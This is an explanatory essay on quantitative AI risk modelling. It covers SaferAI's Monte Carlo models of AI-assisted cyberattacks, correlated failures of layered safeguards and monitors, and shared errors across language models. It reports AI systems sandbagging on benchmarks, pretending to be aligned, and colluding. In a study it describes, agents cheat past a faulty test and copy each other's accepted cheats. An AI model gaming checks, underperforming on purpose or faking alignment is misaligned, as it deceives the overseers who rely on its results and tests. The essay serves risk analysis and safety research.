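Some researchers now model AI risk much as engineers model a power plant, with a sequence of steps, a distribution for each uncertain input and a Monte Carlo simulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. The method avoids the mixing of forecasters that lowered Bates's estimate, but the steps of an attack can still share uncertainty that the simulation leaves out.

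### From a ransomware attack to a distribution of losses

Each of the nine models calculates expected yearly losses from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. One model covers organised criminals who hold a small company's data to ransom.

The analysts estimate the probability of success by splitting the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access. They keep a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The steps therefore combine like the events in a minimal cut set, except that each step is an attacker's success instead of a component's failure.

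The analysts first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using incident reports and other historical data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the results. For gaining higher privileges on the victim's network, for example, the most likely value was 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%. Nine experts then estimated how the factors in the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, each with a range. This took too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so the analysts prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts.

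The program fits a distribution to each estimate. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which never goes above 1 and so avoids the impossible values that a wide lognormal can produce. One trial then runs as follows:

1. The program takes the AI system's benchmark scores as given.
2. It picks one expert at random.
3. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
4. It combines the values into a yearly loss.

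In seven of the nine models, estimated losses were higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

### Which inputs move together

Step 2 treats each expert's estimates as one correlation group, so an expert's high or low values stay together. Murray and colleagues chose this procedure because experts' estimates are correlated.

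The benchmark scores are a second link between the steps, because a higher score can raise the probability of every step. Conditioning on the score therefore accounts for some of the correlation between them, as Murray and colleagues point out. Little correlation would remain if the score exactly measured how useful the AI would be in a real attack. But two systems with the same score may differ in how useful they are, and an expert who overestimates what a score means will probably do so for several steps.

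Within one expert's answers, and for a given score, the program draws the factors separately. The methodology offers two ways to link them. An analyst can add a common parent, an uncertain quantity, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. If the cause of the dependence is unclear, the analyst can use a copula, a function that makes quantities rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. For simplicity, the analysts used neither method in the cyber models.

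The published range for gaining privileges gives an idea of how much this could matter. A beta distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points fits it closely. If n steps all had this distribution and shared all their uncertainty, the mean probability that all of them succeed would be

E(Xⁿ) = 12 / [(n + 3)(n + 4)]

If two attack steps share a single draw for their uncertain success probability, with a mean of 60%, the mean probability that both succeed is 0.40, only 11% more than the 0.36 from separate draws. The difference is small because a probability of 60% cannot rise by a large factor, whereas a valve's failure probability of one in a thousand can. But the difference grows with the number of steps, and separate draws understate the mean by a factor of 2.1 for five steps and 11 for ten. These figures are upper limits, since steps rarely share all their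 uncertainty.

The error grows quickly with the number of steps because every pair can be correlated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, count 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. They write that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Murray is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from SaferAI itself.

### An attack in which skill affects every step

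Suppose an attack has five steps, and we know the AI's benchmark score but not its skill in real attacks. That skill is either low or high, with equal probability. Given the skill, each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Step | Low skill | High skill | Average | Given success at the previous step | Given success at all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
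| Run code | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Gain privileges | 50% | 90% | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| Spread through the network | 40% | 80% | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Lock the data | 60% | 90% | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Whole attack | 1.0% | 31% | 7.6% | 11% | 16% |

The correct probability for the whole attack is 16%, the average of 1.0% and 31%. Multiplying the averages gives less than half of that.

The last two columns matter because the SaferAI analysts asked experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. Murray and colleagues argue that this is enough to estimate the probability of the whole attack correctly. That is true if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as in an attack that ends at the first failure. But an expert who thinks only about the previous step ignores what the earlier successes reveal about the AI's skill, and gets 11%. Asking experts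 to assume that every earlier step has succeeded would remove the ambiguity.

Experts who update fully will give the figures in the last column. If a program then also drew one skill level per trial, it would count skill twice, as with the three-step chain. Separate draws around those figures would give the right mean, but the results would not show that the true probability is either 1% or 31%.

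Skill can also affect the other factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are 100 attackers if skill is low and 300 if it is high, and each makes one attempt a year.

| Factors that share one draw of skill | Expected successful attacks per year |
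|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The five steps | 32 |
| The five steps and the number of attackers | 47 |

An analyst who corrects only the steps still misses about a third of the expected attacks.

The SaferAI method also treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent, apart from any steps they share. This biases the result the other way. With two ways to gain access, each with a 20% chance of working at low skill and 60% at high skill, assuming independence gives a 64% chance that at least one works, while the correct figure is 60%. This offsets only a little of the error from multiplying the steps.

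The SaferAI models already contain most of the inputs for a shared draw. Murray and colleagues note that an analyst can replace the fixed benchmark score with a distribution over scores. If this distribution described the AI's real skill, each trial could draw one level and use the experts' existing estimates for that level at every step. Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks, so the program would also have to draw the two benchmarks' levels together.

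A more general approach is to model the dependences directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses phishing as a case study and proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each uncertain quantity has a probability for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. The difficulty is the number of probabilities needed, which is 1,024 for a step with ten yes-or-no influences. A single skill variable with five levels needs only five per step, which is about what the SaferAI experts already provided.

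### Errors that affect every model at once

All nine cyber models assume that benchmark tests measure an AI system's abilities correctly. Testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues write that including this possibility would add a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all the risk models and outweigh every other input. An analyst who added up the nine scenarios as if their errors were independent would expect some errors to cancel, but this error would not cancel.

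The language model used in place of experts is another shared source of error. In the ransomware model, the analysts found that its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If its estimates are also too low for the other eight scenarios, picking one of its five personas per trial cannot correct this, because all five come from the same model.

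In biology, analysts have less data to catch such errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the SaferAI method for biological attacks, assigning a distribution to each stage and multiplying across the stages. Because there have been few past attacks, most of the estimates would have to come from expert panels. If a panel misjudged how much AI helps with laboratory work in general, the error could affect several stages, and there would be no incident records to reveal it.

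### Safeguards that rest on one assumption

Developers often protect an AI system with several layers of safeguards, such as safety training, a filter on its answers and a monitor that watches its actions. The layers resemble redundant valves, since harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add no protection.

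Real safeguards are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time in tests, and that using this figure for any layer relies on the same assumption, that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real use. Suppose also that this assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case each layer fails half the time in real use.

| Method | One layer | Three layers | Four layers |
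|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the test results | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Average each layer, then multiply | 3.5% | 0.004% | 0.00014% |
| Multiply under each possibility, then average | 3.5% | 0.63% | 0.31% |

The last row is correct. An analyst who allows for the doubtful assumption in each layer separately still understates the three-layer risk by a factor of about 150. That analyst would also calculate that a fourth layer cuts the risk by a factor of 29, when it only halves it.

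Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% chance that the tests are misleading. If better evidence lowered that chance to 1%, the risk with three layers would fall to 0.13%. Adding two more layers instead would lower the risk only to 0.16%. A developer in this position would do better to check whether the tests predict real behaviour than to build more safeguards that depend on the tests being right.

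#### Which alignment techniques share failure modes?

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

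- very advanced AI or sudden jumps in ability;
- systems that learn early to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour;
- tasks that are nearly as hard to evaluate as to perform;
- alignment training that generalises dangerously to new situations.

The last condition resembles the assumption in the example above, because a system may behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to it. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

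Some combinations of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers identify and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition in Dung and Mai's table that clearly threatens both, so they recommend research on using the two together. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

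The table is a weak basis for calculating a probability. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. It is also inconsistent with the text in places. For example, it lists one technique, iterated amplification, as free of problems with deception and collusion between AI systems, but Dung and Mai suggest in the text that it may be prone to both. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, gives good reason not to multiply the failure rates of the three common training methods, but it can't be used to calculate the probability that all three fail.

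### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly by asking different language models the same questions. The results matter for safeguards in which one model checks another, and for risk estimates that combine several models' forecasts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Such agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. A company that picks the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore pick a pair that makes many of the same errors.

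*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, whereas 15 independent models would all be wrong on only 0.003% even if each was right just half the time. Some questions are harder than others, which makes models fail together, but a safeguard would also face hard cases.

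Forecasting errors are also correlated. For three models from different companies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 over 568 questions, with a mean of 0.77. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to the same paper, and at 0.2 three of them would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures may come from different questions.

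These correlations are closer to common-cause failure than to the state-of-knowledge correlation. Even if an analyst knew exactly how often each of two models errs, the models could fail on the same questions, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The analyst would also need to measure how often they fail together. Tests on law and forecasting show that this overlap can be large, but it could be larger or smaller for two safety monitors.

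### When one agent's behaviour changes another's

AI agents that work together can also influence each other directly. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault.

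In teams that shared a record of their work, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work. When it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Consider two agents, where the first has seen no cheating and has a 4% chance of cheating, and the second then sees the first's accepted work. If the two cheated independently, each with a 4% chance, there would be a 0.16% chance that both cheat. These results imply a chance of about 3.8%, which is about 24 times as high.

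A risk model therefore needs a separate probability that one agent cheats because another did, much like the term that Bozoki and Kohut added for a valve that fails when its neighbour's failure puts it under pressure. More data on agents working alone would not provide this probability. Keeping agents apart would remove this influence between them, but if the analyst does not know how often a certain model cheats, isolated copies of that model still share one uncertain rate.

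Vaid also found a common cause of cheating that required no contact between agents. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Giving the same sentence to a thousand isolated agents could therefore make many of them cheat.

The strength of the influence varied. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty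 test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

Warnings helped most when they came before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned the team, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Review helped less than its error rate would suggest. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats (0.6%), but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, cheated themselves.
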